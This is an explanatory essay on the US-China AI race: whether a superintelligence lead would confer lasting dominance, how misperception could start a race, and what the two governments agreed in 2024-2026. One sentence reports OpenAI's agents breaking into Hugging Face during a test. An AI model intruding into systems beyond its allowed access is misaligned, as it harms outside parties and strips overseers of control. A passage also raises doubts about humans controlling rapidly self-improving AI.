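Neither game fits if China is a pure follower, because China would then soon have to slow down if America did. A country that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals may also rank the outcomes differently, since it can benefit from AI without being first. If a government believed that racing would probably destroy its own country, it should slow down whatever its rival did.

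In both games, each country also chooses only once. But governments and companies choose again with every new model, so one country could slow down a little, watch what the other does, and then decide whether to keep going slowly. This works only if each can see what the other is doing. Large data centers are fairly easy to see, but a better training method could stay secret for months.

### Would the winner dominate?

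Being second for a few months would be unpleasant for American companies, but it would be a disaster for the country only if China could turn those months into lasting control. The claim that China could do this depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage.

In Sheehan's paraphrase, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that "it's all over" if America loses to China, and that a China with superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient.

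Rendall and colleagues explain that if AI began to improve itself, a short lead could grow very quickly. Superintelligence might then find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. Nuclear weapons deter attacks because the victim can strike back, so a country that lost that ability would have little choice but to obey.

Sheehan doubts it. He told Thompson that people who work on nuclear security "have a very hard time getting behind that idea," and he stressed that a country might not understand the powerful tool it had invented. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons on the first attempt, without rehearsal. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks a threatened country could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think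 spies would soon steal the leading country's secrets.

These objections are strong if AI becomes only somewhat better than it is today, but weaker if it becomes far more intelligent than people. Nobody can say what such an AI could do, though that uncertainty doesn't make Bessent right.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in the best models would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars, and China is strong in several of these. Bauschard also asks why America would still be able to control AI that was powerful enough to make all of them irrelevant.

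That question is a problem for anyone who wants to race to superintelligence, because the rapid self-improvement that could turn a lead of a few months into dominance would also leave people the least time to check what they were building. As a decisive advantage becomes more plausible, the winning government becomes less likely to be the one that benefits from it.

### How could a mistaken belief start a race?

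A false belief that China is racing could become true if America acts on it. Suppose American leaders conclude that China is secretly rushing to build superintelligence. They spend more on AI, tighten export controls and announce that they intend to dominate. Chinese leaders can't tell whether America is protecting itself or preparing to coerce them, so they assume the latter and gather chips and engineers into a crash program. American analysts discover the program and take it as proof that China was racing from the start.

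Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each country makes the other less safe by trying to protect itself. AI may be especially prone to it because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes and missiles, and tests of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead. A government that feared, even mistakenly, that the other side could destroy its nuclear weapons might be quicker to use them in a crisis.

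Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did "not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." They want America to put AI safety first, at home and in cooperation with others, and not to provoke a race. If they are right about China, the worst version of the race can still be avoided.

Some events fit the first steps of this story. American chip controls made China's search for domestic chips more urgent, and Washington's talk of dominance may have weakened people in China who argue for safety. But DeepSeek's alarm in 2026 came from a real American model, and a country can react to a rival's actual progress without any misunderstanding. The evidence so far shows that America influences the pace of Chinese AI, but not that American misreading has caused a race.

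American leaders could do harm by misjudging China in either direction. If they paused for a year because they believed China was a pure follower, and it turned out to be an independent racer, the United States would restart six months behind China instead of level with it. If they refused to pause because they believed China was an independent racer, and it was really a pure follower, they would have given up a year of safety research to protect a lead they could have regained in six months. Which mistake is worse depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks Chinese dominance would be compared with uncontrolled AI.

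### What have the two governments agreed?

The clearest agreement between the two governments dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House announced that both leaders had affirmed the need for people to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the official Chinese summary included the same point. The agreement does not provide for inspections. Both leaders probably gave up little by making it, since neither government had announced any plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons, but it is a specific limit that both have publicly accepted.

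The next step came in September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, when the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits," according to a White House fact sheet quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The next exchange was due by November. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced the channel and said they would speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

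The channel's basic design isn't public. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents the channel would cover or what each government would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

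The White House said both governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Two months later, Chinese state media were still using "artificial intelligence" in English.

Bessent described the dialogue more fully on November 10, before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He expected the countries to share ways to test advanced models before release and keep people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings. But he was describing what he expected, not an agreement, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment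 to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes opening remarks in which Trump talked about energy, Iran and trade. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" for AI, but hadn't defined them. The same day, Trump said he wouldn't allow strong regulation.

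Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview he said more narrowly that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. The narrower version would allow AI to make many smaller decisions alone, such as which drone to shoot down. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

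China's official account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention guardrails or an agreement on military AI, so Beijing hasn't publicly confirmed what Trump and Bessent said. They could still be right, because official summaries leave things out.

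| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 2024 | People must control the decision to use them | The same | Agreed in principle |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but with no public rules |
| "Minimum guardrails," November 2026 | The leaders agreed these would be good to have | Not in the official summary | Announced by Washington, undefined |
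| Military decisions, November 2026 | People must always be involved | Xi wants AI kept under human control; no military agreement in the official summary | Announced by Washington, with unclear scope |

None of this tests whether China would slow down, because neither government has asked the other to. Washington has set its own limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance," according to Stan. Bessent told CNBC that American labs must keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

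The talks could still be useful whether China is racing, following or mostly interested in factories. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might think the US government had ordered an attack. A prompt warning could prevent that mistake. Sharing safety tests could also help, particularly if Chinese labs plan to rely on American safety research. But sharing tests could teach a rival how to pass them, so the governments would have to choose carefully what to share.

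Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A shared definition of a serious incident, or the names of the offices that would answer messages sent through the channel, would be better evidence of progress than another statement that people should control AI.
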